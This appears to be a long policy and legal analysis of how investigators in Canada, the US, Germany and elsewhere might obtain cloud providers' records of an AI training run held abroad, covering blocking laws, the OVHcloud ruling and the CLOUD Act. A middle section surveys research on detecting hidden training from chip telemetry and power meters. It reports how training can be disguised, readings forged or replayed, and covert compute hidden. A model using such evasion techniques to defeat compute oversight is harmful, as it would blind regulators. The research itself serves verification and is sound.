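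If the prosecutors want to keep the order, they must ask a German court to review it, and the provider does not have to comply in the meantime. The court first decides whether Swiss law applies and forbids disclosure. If so, the court considers the interest that the Swiss law protects, each country's connection to the crime, the provider's connection to Switzerland, Germany's interest in the evidence, and the penalties the provider could suffer. It gives particular weight to the first two. If a developer in Singapore attacked German hospitals, the connection to the crime would clearly favour Germany.

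The Regulation also provides that storage location alone cannot establish a substantial connection between the provider and the foreign country. However, a provider with a training cluster in Switzerland could point to its building, staff and electricity contract there as further connections.

The European Commission's 2018 draft would have given foreign governments a stronger role. According to the Cross Border Data Forum, it contained two procedures, one of them for foreign laws that protect fundamental rights or national security. Under that procedure, the court would have had to consult the foreign state, which could have blocked the order by objecting. An EU Council paper from the same year included an option to merge the procedures and drop the duty to hear the foreign state. The final text has one procedure, and the court decides for itself, though it should ask the foreign authorities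 for information when the conflict concerns fundamental rights, national security or defence.

Providers may have trouble preparing a good objection because they normally receive a standard certificate, not the order itself. Salgado and colleagues warn that providers may therefore be unable to see defects in the order. A provider that refuses without an accepted reason risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

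The three tests differ most in the records and countries they cover:

| | US common-law comity | CLOUD Act motion | e-Evidence Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Any | Content only | Any that the order covers |
| Whose law counts | Any foreign state's | A state with a CLOUD Act agreement | Any state outside the EU |
| Time to object | Set by the order or the judge | 14 days | 10 days |
| While the court decides | Provider must ask for a delay | Provider normally keeps the files | Order is suspended |
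| Records created or stored abroad | A point against disclosure | Not a listed factor | Storage alone is not a substantial connection |

Article 17 covers only the laws of countries outside the EU, so a provider could not use it to challenge a German order on the basis of the French blocking law.

### Virtual presence in Canada

Canadian courts have focused more on the preliminary question of whether they can give orders to a company that has no office in Canada. In *Brecknell* (2018), police wanted data from Craigslist, an American classified ads website. Craigslist said it would hand over the data if police got a production order, but two judges refused to make one against a company outside the country. The British Columbia Court of Appeal disagreed and held that a "virtual presence" in Canada was enough.

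Other courts have followed it. The Alberta Court of Appeal did so in *Love* (2022), a case about Facebook data that police had already obtained. It declined to follow a Newfoundland judge who had refused an order against Facebook in 2018, according to Mondaq's *Canadian case law trending to compel production of data by foreign corporations*. The judge had reasoned that the Criminal Code does not expressly extend production orders abroad, and that a local court would struggle to enforce one. A Quebec court then ordered Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to produce data accessible only in California, according to Mondaq's *Quebec Superior Court orders that corporations must provide information to police*.

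Facebook and Craigslist had been willing to comply. OVHcloud was not, and French law gave it a reason to refuse.

### The OVHcloud case

On 19 April 2024 a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud's French parent and its Montreal subsidiary to produce customer information linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted subscriber details and metadata for a national security investigation, but not the content of communications.

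The parent company argued that it did not operate in Canada or store the data there, that its subsidiary did not control the data, and that the French blocking law prohibited disclosure. It preserved the records so that the police could get them by treaty. The French authorities confirmed that the blocking law applied and offered to speed up a treaty request, but the police insisted on the order.

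On 25 September 2025 Justice Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice upheld it against both companies. Her reasons, as privacylawyer.ca reports them, dealt with five issues:

- **Control.** The subsidiary had helped police with foreign records before and was able to preserve data, which was enough to find that it had possession or control.
- **Jurisdiction.** The parent had a virtual presence, because OVHcloud runs data centres in Canada and its website presents the group as one global business.
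- **French law.** The blocking law applied, but France had rarely enforced it and there was no real risk of prosecution.
- **The treaty.** Police may choose between a treaty request and a production order, and a treaty request can be slow.
- **Discretion.** The national security interest outweighed the concerns about comity.

The judge gave the companies until 27 October to comply. The companies asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling and to suspend it in the meantime. According to heise online, their lawyers argued that Canadian courts should avoid orders that compel people in friendly states to commit crimes at home, especially when a treaty offers a legal alternative. No decision on that request appears to have been published.

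On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud confirmed that the Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. The companies intend to contest the charges, and no verdict has been reported as of December 2026. Failing to comply carries a fine of up to C$250,000. It is an offence only if the company has no "lawful excuse", so the criminal court may have to consider French law again. Prosecutors would have to prove that the companies intended to obstruct justice, which looks difficult if they preserved the records and openly explained why they would not release them.

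### Was the ruling right?

David Fraser, the lawyer who writes privacylawyer.ca, thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He represents companies that receive police demands, so he is not neutral, but his objections are specific enough to test.

Fraser first challenges *Brecknell*, arguing that Craigslist accepted Canadian jurisdiction by offering to comply, so the case offers little guidance about a company that refuses. But later courts treated virtual presence as sufficient by itself, and OVHcloud's group has two data centres in Canada, a larger presence than Craigslist had there. The data centres are weaker evidence, though, because they belong to the group and the judge needed to know what the parent itself did in Canada.

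A later decision by a higher Ontario court supports Fraser on this. *When Corporate Boundaries Blur* (Arabi, 2026) describes *R v. Binance*, in which the Superior Court applied the *Brecknell* test separately to each company in a cryptocurrency group. One foreign company had a virtual presence because it still charged Canadian account holders fees. Another, which owned the website's domain, had none, even though it had legal possession of the bitcoin and Canadian employees worked for it. On this approach, a shared brand would not be enough to reach OVHcloud's parent, but contracts with Canadian customers might be. *Binance* concerned an order freezing property, so it does not strictly settle the point for production orders.

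Fraser also argues that Parliament never authorised production orders against people wholly outside Canada. The Criminal Code provides that the orders have effect "throughout Canada", and the Supreme Court requires Parliament to be explicit when it legislates in breach of other states' sovereignty. The Canadian government seems to share some of his doubts. Its Bill C-22 would let a judge authorise police to request subscriber information and transmission data from a foreign company. Geist (2026), in *Scoping in the Tech Giants*, explains that the company would have no legal duty to answer, and The Deep Dive's *Why Bill C-22 Still Gives Police Warrantless Reach* reports that officials agreed. Police would hardly need this power if *Brecknell* is right, because they could already get a binding order.

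The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2026, and a Senate committee proposed amendments on 26 November, according to Clubic's *Menacé de devoir surveiller ses utilisateurs*. The bill would not necessarily end the dispute, because prosecutors could argue that requests supplement binding orders rather than replace them.

Article 18 of the Budapest Convention, which Fraser does not discuss, gives the judge some help. Canada and France have both joined the convention, and Article 18 lets a state empower its authorities to order a provider that offers services in its territory to produce subscriber information relating to those services. That would help Canada get a customer's name, but it would help less with the metadata, or with a customer who had rented a French server and never used OVHcloud's Canadian services.

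Fraser's criticism of the finding on control is persuasive. A subsidiary does not normally control its parent, and passing on records that the parent agrees to release does not prove that the subsidiary could take them without permission. The judge cited a Quebec case in which TD Bank had to produce a foreign subsidiary's records, but in that case the parent was in Canada. Fraser concludes that a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary would now be prudent to refuse to pass on its parent's records, since a court may treat doing so as proof of control. But even if he is right about control, the order against the parent could stand if the court had jurisdiction over the parent.

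His best argument is that the treaty offered a quicker route. French authorities had said they would process a request in weeks, and the records were already safe. Two years and three months after the order, the police were bringing charges against the company that held the records. The judge could not know how long the dispute would last, and courts have reason not to let companies pick the procedure they prefer. But under *Aérospatiale*, the availability of an alternative is one of five central factors, and a treaty partner's written offer of quick help is about the strongest evidence of an alternative that a court could have.

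The national security investigation may explain why the judge was unwilling to wait, but it is less clear why it justified ignoring a route that might have been faster. Investigators sometimes prefer not to tell another government what they are looking for, though France already knew about the order.

Fraser also warns that Canada will have no principled basis to object if a French or Chinese court orders a Toronto company to break Canadian law. A November 2025 government white paper acknowledged that storing data in Canada, or using a Canadian supplier, does not guarantee that foreign courts have no jurisdiction (The Canadian Press, *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*, 2025). The United States has claimed similar powers for decades, but Canada's ruling makes Canadian complaints about the practice less convincing.

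### Do rarely enforced laws count for less?

In *Aérospatiale*, the US Supreme Court treated a blocking law's terms and enforcement as relevant because they help to identify what the foreign state wants to protect. France's law covers nearly all commercial and technical information, and prosecutors seldom use it, so a judge can learn little from it about whether France cares about a particular invoice. A French official could fairly ask how often France must prosecute before foreign judges give its law more weight.

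In the best-known French prosecution, France's highest court in 2007 upheld a €10,000 fine on a French lawyer who had sought information from a company director for use in a US lawsuit. The case did not change American practice much, and in 2010 a New York judge distinguished it because the lawyer had misled the director. Courts have more reason to take Switzerland's law seriously since the 2021 conviction over client files.

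The Ontario ruling does not clearly separate the risk to the company from the host state's interest. The frequency of prosecution is good evidence of the first but poor evidence of the second. An employee who faces no real danger of prison needs less protection. But if most French companies obey the law and send foreign requests to SISSE, the French agency that handles them, there will be few offences to prosecute. Fraser is therefore right that a judge should not dismiss a law as unimportant because trials are rare, but wrong if he means that the actual risk is irrelevant.

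The wording of the Criminal Code also supports him. A judge may cancel or change a production order for data that is "otherwise protected from disclosure by law", whether or not that law is likely to be enforced. The word "may" allows the judge to then consider the risk of enforcement as one reason among others for keeping the order.

If foreign judges discount unenforced laws, host states have a reason to prosecute. France would need only a few well-publicised cases to show that it enforces its law, and the defendants would probably be providers or employees who had obeyed a foreign court. The March 2026 bill to raise the French fines would add to the pressure, but judges will not give the law more weight if France never imposes the higher fines.

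Prosecution makes the point, but it punishes the company caught between two states. A government can protect the same interest by answering treaty requests quickly and publishing how long they take. The OVHcloud ruling weakens the incentive to do so, because France's offer made no difference in that case. Canadian judges have been more flexible when foreign law is easy to accommodate. In a lawsuit against BMW, an Ontario appeal court let the company black out irrelevant personal data to respect the EU's privacy rules, according to *International comity prevails* by Fasken, BMW's own law firm.

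### One training run in France, then in China

Suppose the Singaporean developer trained its model on 32,500 H100s near Paris, in a data centre run by the Seattle provider's French subsidiary. Ohio prosecutors first obtain a court order for the customer's identity and chip-hours, then a warrant for the saved versions of the model. The provider objects to both under French law. It can't use the CLOUD Act's motion to quash, because France has no CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States, so the judge applies the *Aérospatiale* factors.

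The first demand, for the customer's name, is important because prosecutors may have no suspect without it. The roughly 70 million chip-hours for a 90-day rental show that the customer had enough computing power for a very large model, but not that its model attacked the hospitals. The saved models could link the customer's model to the attack if investigators can compare them with the tool used. If only the developer holds the encryption keys, the saved models are nearly useless, and the judge should treat them as having little importance to the case.

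Specificity also favours the first demand, which can name one account and one period. A warrant for every saved version of a model could cover an enormous amount of data. If a developer saved a 405-billion-parameter model every six hours for 90 days, the 360 versions would take up at least 290 terabytes. The prosecutors would do better to ask for the final version and a few others from named dates.

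The French subsidiary created the machine logs in France, and the developer created its models there, so the origin of both is a reason for the court to refuse the order. The invoices are different if the provider produces them in Seattle, because then nobody in France has to do anything.

The treaty is the provider's best argument in France. Prosecutors can ask the French authorities to collect both sets of records, and the offer in the OVHcloud case is evidence that France can act in weeks. The judge might give prosecutors 60 days to try this while requiring the provider to preserve everything. Waiting for the saved models does little harm if the files are safe and the attacks have stopped. If the attackers are still active, even a few weeks may be too long to wait for the customer's name.

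The United States has an interest in investigating a serious crime with American victims. France has a general interest in having foreign police use its procedures, but little interest in a Singaporean company's invoices. France's interest in the saved models would be much stronger if the developer were French and the model were strategically important.

A US contempt fine of $50,000 a day would exceed €90,000, the most France can fine a company, within three days, so obeying the American judge would cost the provider less. The risk of prison for its employees matters more, but the judge will want evidence that France might prosecute them.

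A provider can show good faith by referring the order to SISSE, keeping the records and offering the judge whatever it can lawfully disclose. Keeping the records can itself conflict with European duties to erase personal data. Kennedys' *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* describes this conflict in the case of a May 2025 order by a New York federal court, which required OpenAI to preserve data in a copyright lawsuit. For a training run, the problem would mainly concern engineers' names and login records.

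If the same cluster were in Shanghai, where a foreign cloud company needs a Chinese partner, the judge would first have to decide whether the Seattle company controls the records. If its engineers can open the billing system, it probably controls the invoices and the records of chip-hours. If only the partner holds the storage account, the Seattle company may be unable to produce the saved models, in which case a court should not punish it for failing to do so.

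If the records are stored in China, the importance, specificity and origin factors stay the same. The provider's argument that the state should use the treaty instead becomes much weaker, because the 2019 ruling accepted that requests to China for bank records were probably futile. The provider would need to prove that China now answers such requests, or get approval from the Chinese authorities. China can claim a broader interest, since its law covers any data stored on the mainland. A court would give some weight to an official letter objecting to the disclosure, and more if the letter concerned a Chinese developer's saved models rather than a Singaporean customer's chip-hours.

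The hardship is also greater. The maximum fine of 5 million yuan equals about two weeks of contempt fines at $50,000 a day, but the company could also lose its licence, and the Chinese police could act against its local staff. A judge who takes those risks seriously might still order disclosure but reduce the fines for refusing.

| Host and records | Probable US ruling | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
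| France, identity and chip-hours | Order to produce, perhaps after a short wait for the treaty | Prosecutors get them from Seattle or from France |
| France, saved models | Treaty first if the files are safe; otherwise an order | Prosecutors get the files, but may not be able to read them |
| China, identity and chip-hours | Order to produce, with daily fines | Provider hands over any copies in Seattle and may refuse the rest |
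| China, saved models | Order only if the provider controls the files | Probably a long dispute, and perhaps no files |

An Ontario court that followed the OVHcloud ruling would be less likely to wait for France. It could immediately order disclosure of the identity and chip-hours, though US law would stop the Seattle provider from giving Canadian police the saved models without US legal process. A German court could not treat the French law as a conflict under Article 17. It could consider the Chinese law, but storing the records in Shanghai would not by itself defeat the order.

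## What a provider can hand over and what it would show

Even if the Canadian investigators get past every legal obstacle and the Seattle provider sends them all its records on the Swiss training run, they may be unable to read the developer's files. The records they can read may prove less than they hoped.

### What the provider can read

If only the customer has the keys, the provider cannot read the encrypted files on its own disks, because standard encryption is practically unbreakable. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* points out that data is vulnerable while in use, because chips normally have to decrypt it to process it.

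This weakness helps investigators only during a training run. Once the run ends and the chips are used for other work, the decrypted data is gone, and a provider ordered to hand over existing records can produce only the encrypted files.

Confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted data in a sealed part of the chip, removes most of this weakness. A skilled attacker can still sometimes infer the data from the processor's power use and tiny differences in timing. Fully homomorphic encryption would let chips work on data without decrypting it, but it takes so much extra computing that few customers use it.

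Some providers also offer "sovereign" regions, which are data centres run separately from the rest of their cloud, typically with local staff. These regions reduce the number of people who can open records, but they do not make the records unreadable. In an ordinary region, according to Computer Weekly, a customer with a standard support contract accepts "follow-the-sun" support by default, so engineers in other countries take over when the local working day ends. If only the Swiss staff can open the logs, the American company has a better argument that it does not control them, although a parent company may still have a legal right to its subsidiary's records.

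The table shows the likely position for each kind of training record.

| Records | Readable if the customer holds the keys? | Readable with confidential computing? | Who could open them in a sovereign region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment, logins | Yes | Yes | Local staff, and head office if it manages accounts |
| Invoices and chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Local staff, and head office if it does the billing |
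| Power use and traffic volumes | Yes | Yes | Local staff |
| Readings from inside the machines | Yes, if the provider collects them | Perhaps only in part | Local staff |
| Code, training data, saved models | No | No | Only the customer, if it holds the keys |

The provider can still read the records in the top three rows because it needs them to run its business, and even a sealed chip draws electricity through the provider's cables.

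### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours do not show whether a customer trained a model or ran a finished one for millions of users (inference). Researchers have tested Heim and colleagues' claim that a provider can tell the two apart from the outside, even when someone tries to hide the training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip. They used these readings to teach a program to recognise training. The program was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training.

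Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each disguise after teaching it the other 19. Its average accuracy was 92%, but it caught only 43% to 87% of the training disguised by someone who had studied how an earlier version worked. It did best on disguised jobs that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of them. That is encouraging because large training runs use thousands of chips, though the experiments never used more than eight.

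The 3% error rate could make most flags wrong, because few customers are hiding anything. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large rentals and ten of them conceal a training run. If the error rates hold for whole rentals, the program would flag nearly all ten, plus about 30 innocent customers, so about three in four flags would be wrong. A flag could justify asking the customer a question, but it would be a poor reason to make a company break Swiss law.

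Whoever controls the machines can forge the readings or replay old ones from permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. A cloud provider has little reason to falsify readings for a customer, but a customer that rents bare machines and installs its own software may control the readings itself.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and their program sorted them with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with inference, went undetected in 12%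 to 52% of cases. After they added a rule to look for the brief dip in power when training updates the model, the program detected at least 98%.

Gargiulo and Kulp note that using such sensors for oversight would require separate regulation, so the Seattle provider would almost certainly have no such readings to hand over if ordered to.

### What a building's power meter shows

Data centres meter the power a whole building draws. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a program could find this rhythm in simulated power data. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

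The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Hourly averages are enough for an electricity bill, but they would hide the rhythm. They can show that the chips were busy, but not that they were training a model. Investigators should therefore ask how often the provider saves a reading before they fight for the Swiss power logs.

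Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried, only one often defeated the program. The strongest version escaped notice for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs, and in a small experiment it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. The method has other gaps:

- Inference in large, regular batches can produce a similar rhythm, so an honest customer could set off the alarm.
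- Batteries between the meter and the chips can smooth the rhythm away, and a data centre may install them simply to protect the power grid.
- In a shared building, the meter does not show whose run caused the rhythm or how large it was.

No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

Power readings are even less reliable for counting operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy an operation uses depends on the chip's settings, the data and the number format. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, they calculate that an operator could hide extra computing equal to at least 41% of a chip's capacity without making its energy use look suspicious. Their worst-case estimate is 116%, which is possible because capacity here means the speed in the declared number format, and hidden work may use a shorter, faster one.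 If an inspector could rerun the declared work under known settings, the operator could hide only about 6%.

The ceiling that investigators can calculate from the provider's bills also depends on the number format. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. An H100 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the developer might have used them, the ceiling for the Swiss cluster rises from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^26. Investigators should therefore use the order to ask which format the customer used, though the provider may not know.

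### Training records that an inspector could verify

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to keep records that would prove what a developer had trained. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would record in detail how training got from one snapshot to the next. An inspector could then rerun a few stretches of the training and check that the results matched the saved snapshots.

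Chips do not yet produce such records, but researchers have designed or tested several parts of a system:

- **Checking declared work.** Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current in one chip during permitted work, then looked for anything different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, but an operator who tampers with the initial recordings can make it miss training without raising an alarm.
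- **Recording network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would store a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would also sample traffic between chips, but notes that sensors placed further from the chips may see too little.
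- **Meters inside chips.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would count their own activity in a sealed area.
- **Testing chips that nobody trusts.** *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures delays in a chip's calculations and memory, which can reveal other work on the same chip.

In their paper on hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues note that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read a chip's meters, and that cryptographic proofs of training need the operator's cooperation. A production order collects only existing records, so a state that wants verifiable ones would have to require them before the training run starts, through a law like the EU's AI Act.

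### Why one provider's records can mislead

The Seattle provider's records could be accurate and still mislead the investigators. If the developer split its run equally among four providers in four countries, using 8,125 H100s at each, every provider would have a record of about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the total. The investigators would need four orders and might face four different blocking laws.

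Splitting a training run across cloud providers used to be impractical because the machines had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods need far less communication, which makes splitting much more feasible, though nobody knows how often developers will try it. A provider might notice a customer's machines repeatedly exchanging large amounts of data with another provider's addresses, but it cannot easily tell what the other machines are doing unless the two providers share information.

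The number of chips is therefore a weaker sign than it first appears. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) casts doubt on whether inspectors could rely on it against a state that can split one large job into several that look harmless. The paper also questions the value of measuring traffic within a server, because both training and inference spread work across chips.

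Resellers can cause the opposite mistake. If a reseller rents a large cluster and divides it among 20 small companies, the operator sees one customer with enough chips for a huge training run. Only the reseller's records show that there was no such run.

Even a single developer uses its chips for many purposes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might report its computing, including 64% for research to improve its models, 19% for serving customers and 7% idle. A year's total chip-hours are therefore weak evidence of the size of any one run.

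Developers that own data centres can also do part of the work there and rent computing power for the rest, in which case the provider's records cover only the rented part. The developer's own logs would cover the remainder, but Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method works against a chip owner only if special hardware stops the owner from forging the readings.

Logs may be missing for ordinary reasons. Nine readings a second from each of 32,500 chips would come to about 2.3 trillion readings over 90 days. A provider has no business reason to keep them all, so a gap in the logs is not evidence that somebody destroyed them. Invoices are more reliable evidence, because both sides have a reason to check and keep them.

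### Why a count of operations says less about a model

Suppose the investigators overcome these problems and establish that the developer used 6 × 10^25 operations. That total would be below the 10^26 threshold in California and South Korea, but it would not show that the model is well behind the best. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, as Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers.

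Some of these models advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

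Lowering the threshold makes a provider's records harder to interpret. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,250 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many more companies can afford that than the $140 million for the Swiss cluster, so a rental of that size is much weaker evidence of what the customer plans to do.

Investigators could also badly underestimate a finished model if the provider's disks held only a version saved partway through training, before reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* cites Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which were almost equally good at predicting text before that stage. Afterwards, o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127.

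A high count is still informative, although a low one does not show that a model is harmless. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the strongest may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A customer that used 10^27 operations very probably built or tried to build a powerful model.

The line between training and inference may also matter less in future. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing while they answer questions, and from fine-tuning that uses far less computing than the original training. Even a test that identified every large training run would miss both.

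### Which records are worth a legal conflict

Investigators have the strongest case for requesting the customer's name, payment details and login records. The provider can read them, the request is narrow, and investigators who don't yet know who the developer is have nobody else to ask. The name may lead only to a shell company, but the payment details identify a bank they can approach next.

Invoices and chip-hour records justify a conflict with host-country law when investigators suspect that a developer has lied about its computing. A regulator checking a declaration under the AI Act does not have to show that the model is dangerous, because the amount of computing itself triggers the duty, so monthly totals would usually be enough. If there is no suspicion, the developer can download the same invoices and hand them over without breaking any blocking law that applies only to the provider.

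Detailed power and chip logs are seldom worth a conflict with host-country law. They are most useful for testing a specific claim, such as that 32,500 chips sat idle for a month. Investigators should have the provider preserve the logs early, ask how detailed they are, and demand them only if such a claim is disputed.

The saved models are the most valuable records in the hospital case, because investigators could compare them with the tool the attackers used. They are also the records the provider is least likely to be able to read and the host state has most reason to protect. Investigators should find out who holds the encryption keys before they ask a judge to override foreign law.

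The developer is the better source for its utilisation figures, training data, test results and plans, because the provider either lacks them or cannot read them. Some developers already volunteer part of this information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Larsen and Dean want developers to publish such figures regularly and have an independent auditor check them.

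A developer that helped attack hospitals will not volunteer anything, so the provider should preserve even the encrypted files. A court that later gains power over the developer may be able to order it to hand over the keys.

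## Agreements between states that give access

If two states agree in advance on how one may obtain records from the other, the provider can comply with one state's law without breaking the other's. Governments wrote most of these agreements for criminal cases, so the agreements suit the Canadian investigators, who are pursuing a crime with victims, much better than a regulator that only wants to know how large a training run was.

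### Mutual legal assistance

To get the Swiss power logs by treaty, Canada's justice department would send the police's request to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice. The office would check it and pass it to a Swiss prosecutor, who would order the data centre to produce the logs. Anyone with a sufficient legal interest in the records could appeal, normally within 30 days of the final order, before the logs went to Canada. The data centre's staff would be obeying a Swiss order, so they would not risk prosecution under Article 271.

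The U.S. Department of Justice says only that such requests can take many months, and published averages are old. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention described six to 24 months as normal. France's offer in the OVHcloud case shows that a willing state can be much faster.

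If a request takes ten months and the police make it on the first day of a 90-day training run, they will get the records about seven months after the run ends. That delay may be acceptable in a prosecution if the logs still exist. Under the Budapest Convention, which Canada and Switzerland have both joined, each country has a contact point that works around the clock. One country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the formal request follows.

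For a regulator, a bigger problem than delay is that these treaties cover criminal matters. Swiss authorities may compel a company to produce evidence for a foreign case only if the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland. Attacking a hospital's computers is a crime in both countries, but a developer that fails to notify the European Commission of a training run faces an administrative fine in the EU and breaks no Swiss law.

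Swiss authorities normally allow the requesting state to use evidence only for the kind of case they agreed to help with, so the Canadian police could not simply forward the logs to an AI regulator. Requests also cover particular records about a suspected offence, so they do not suit a regulator that needs regular readings to follow a training run and may not suspect the company of anything.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the common memorandum under which securities regulators have collected documents for one another since 2002, without needing a criminal case. Well over 100 securities regulators have signed it.

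### CLOUD Act agreements

The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets the United States make executive agreements that remove most of these steps. Only two are in force, with the United Kingdom since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024. British police get an order from a judge, and a British government office sends it directly to the Seattle provider. No US official has to approve it, and the US ban on giving content to foreign governments does not apply.

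An agreement only removes a legal obstacle. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that it neither obliges a provider to comply nor establishes that the other country has jurisdiction. The duty to comply and any penalty for refusing must still come from British law.

The UK agreement covers stored files, live communications, and metadata about the storage or processing of data for a user. It applies to companies that let the public "process or store" data, so it fits chip rental better than the EU's e-Evidence Regulation does. British police could use it to request the developer's saved models, and probably the records of chip use, from Seattle. The agreement covers invoices less clearly, but US law does not stop a provider from giving them to foreign police.

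Several limits rule out AI oversight:

- **Serious crime.** Under the UK agreement, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.
- **Specific targets.** An order must name a person, account or similar identifier and rest on credible facts. An order for every customer that rented more than 10,000 chips last year would fail, because the Act forbids bulk collection.
- **Nationality and location.** British orders may not target US persons anywhere, or anybody in the United States. US orders may not target people in the UK or companies registered there.

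The Singaporean developer falls outside both protected groups, so either country could target its account. If it had signed up through a company in Delaware, the British police would have to use the treaty instead. If an order concerned one of its engineers in Singapore, Britain would normally have to notify Singapore, unless that would harm the investigation.

The agreement does not override a third country's law, such as the Swiss Criminal Code. Executive agreements are also "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require a provider to decrypt files nor stop a government from ordering decryption under its own law.

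British investigators have used the UK agreement far more than American investigators have. According to a November 2024 report to Congress, British investigators sent 20,142 orders to US providers in the first two years, while American investigators sent 63 to British providers. All but 37 of the British orders were for live interception. The Department of Justice had predicted in 2019 that foreign partners would gain the most, since so many of the large providers are American. The figures suggest that British police use the agreement mainly to follow what suspects say to each other. In the hospital case, investigators might obtain the engineers' messages under the agreement sooner than they obtain the model.

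### Talks with the EU and Canada

The EU and the United States began talks on an agreement in 2019 and resumed them in 2023 after a long break. Salgado and colleagues reported that the talks were still unfinished in June 2026. One difficulty is that the CLOUD Act requires the US government to assess a foreign government's legal protections, while the EU negotiates for 27 countries with different criminal procedures.

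An agreement between the EU and the United States could speed up German requests to providers in Seattle. Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act both recognise foreign orders based on an international agreement, so US orders within its terms would also have a lawful route to records in Frankfurt, which they often lack now.

Canada and the United States have been negotiating an access agreement since 2022. Ministers from both countries welcomed the talks at a meeting in Washington that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US and Canada Collaborate to Tackle Cybercrime*, and the talks were still under way in October 2026, according to Juno News' *Can U.S. authorities access your data without a Canadian judge?*. Critics object that US authorities could obtain Canadians' data without a Canadian judge's approval. The British agreement answers part of that objection by protecting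 people in the UK from American orders made under it. It is not yet publicly known whether Canada will get the same protection.

An agreement would help the hospital investigators most in getting the developer's files. They could send a Canadian order to Seattle for the saved models without waiting for a US court to issue a warrant.

### The Budapest protocol, Bill C-22 and the UN convention

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, lets police ask a provider in another member state directly for subscriber information. If the provider does not answer within 30 days, the police can ask its government to enforce the order. That government should serve orders for subscriber information or traffic data on the provider within 45 days, then require the subscriber information within 20 days and the traffic data within 45. The protocol takes effect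 after five ratifications. Serbia and Japan were the first to ratify, in 2023.

The convention's definition of subscriber information includes billing and payment information, which might extend to an invoice for 32,500 chips. Power and chip-use logs are not subscriber information, and they are hard to classify as traffic data, which concerns the origin, route, time and size of a communication. The definition of a service provider is also an awkward fit for a chip rental company. It covers companies that let users communicate and companies that process or store data for those communication services or their users, and a chip rental company would have to fall into the second group.

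Canada needs new legislation to take part fully in these agreements, and Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026) would provide much of it. The bill provides for requests to foreign companies, which the companies may decline. It would also let the justice minister authorise Canadian authorities to arrange enforcement in Canada of a foreign decision compelling disclosure of subscriber information or transmission data. Foreign police would need this measure if the cluster were in Montreal.

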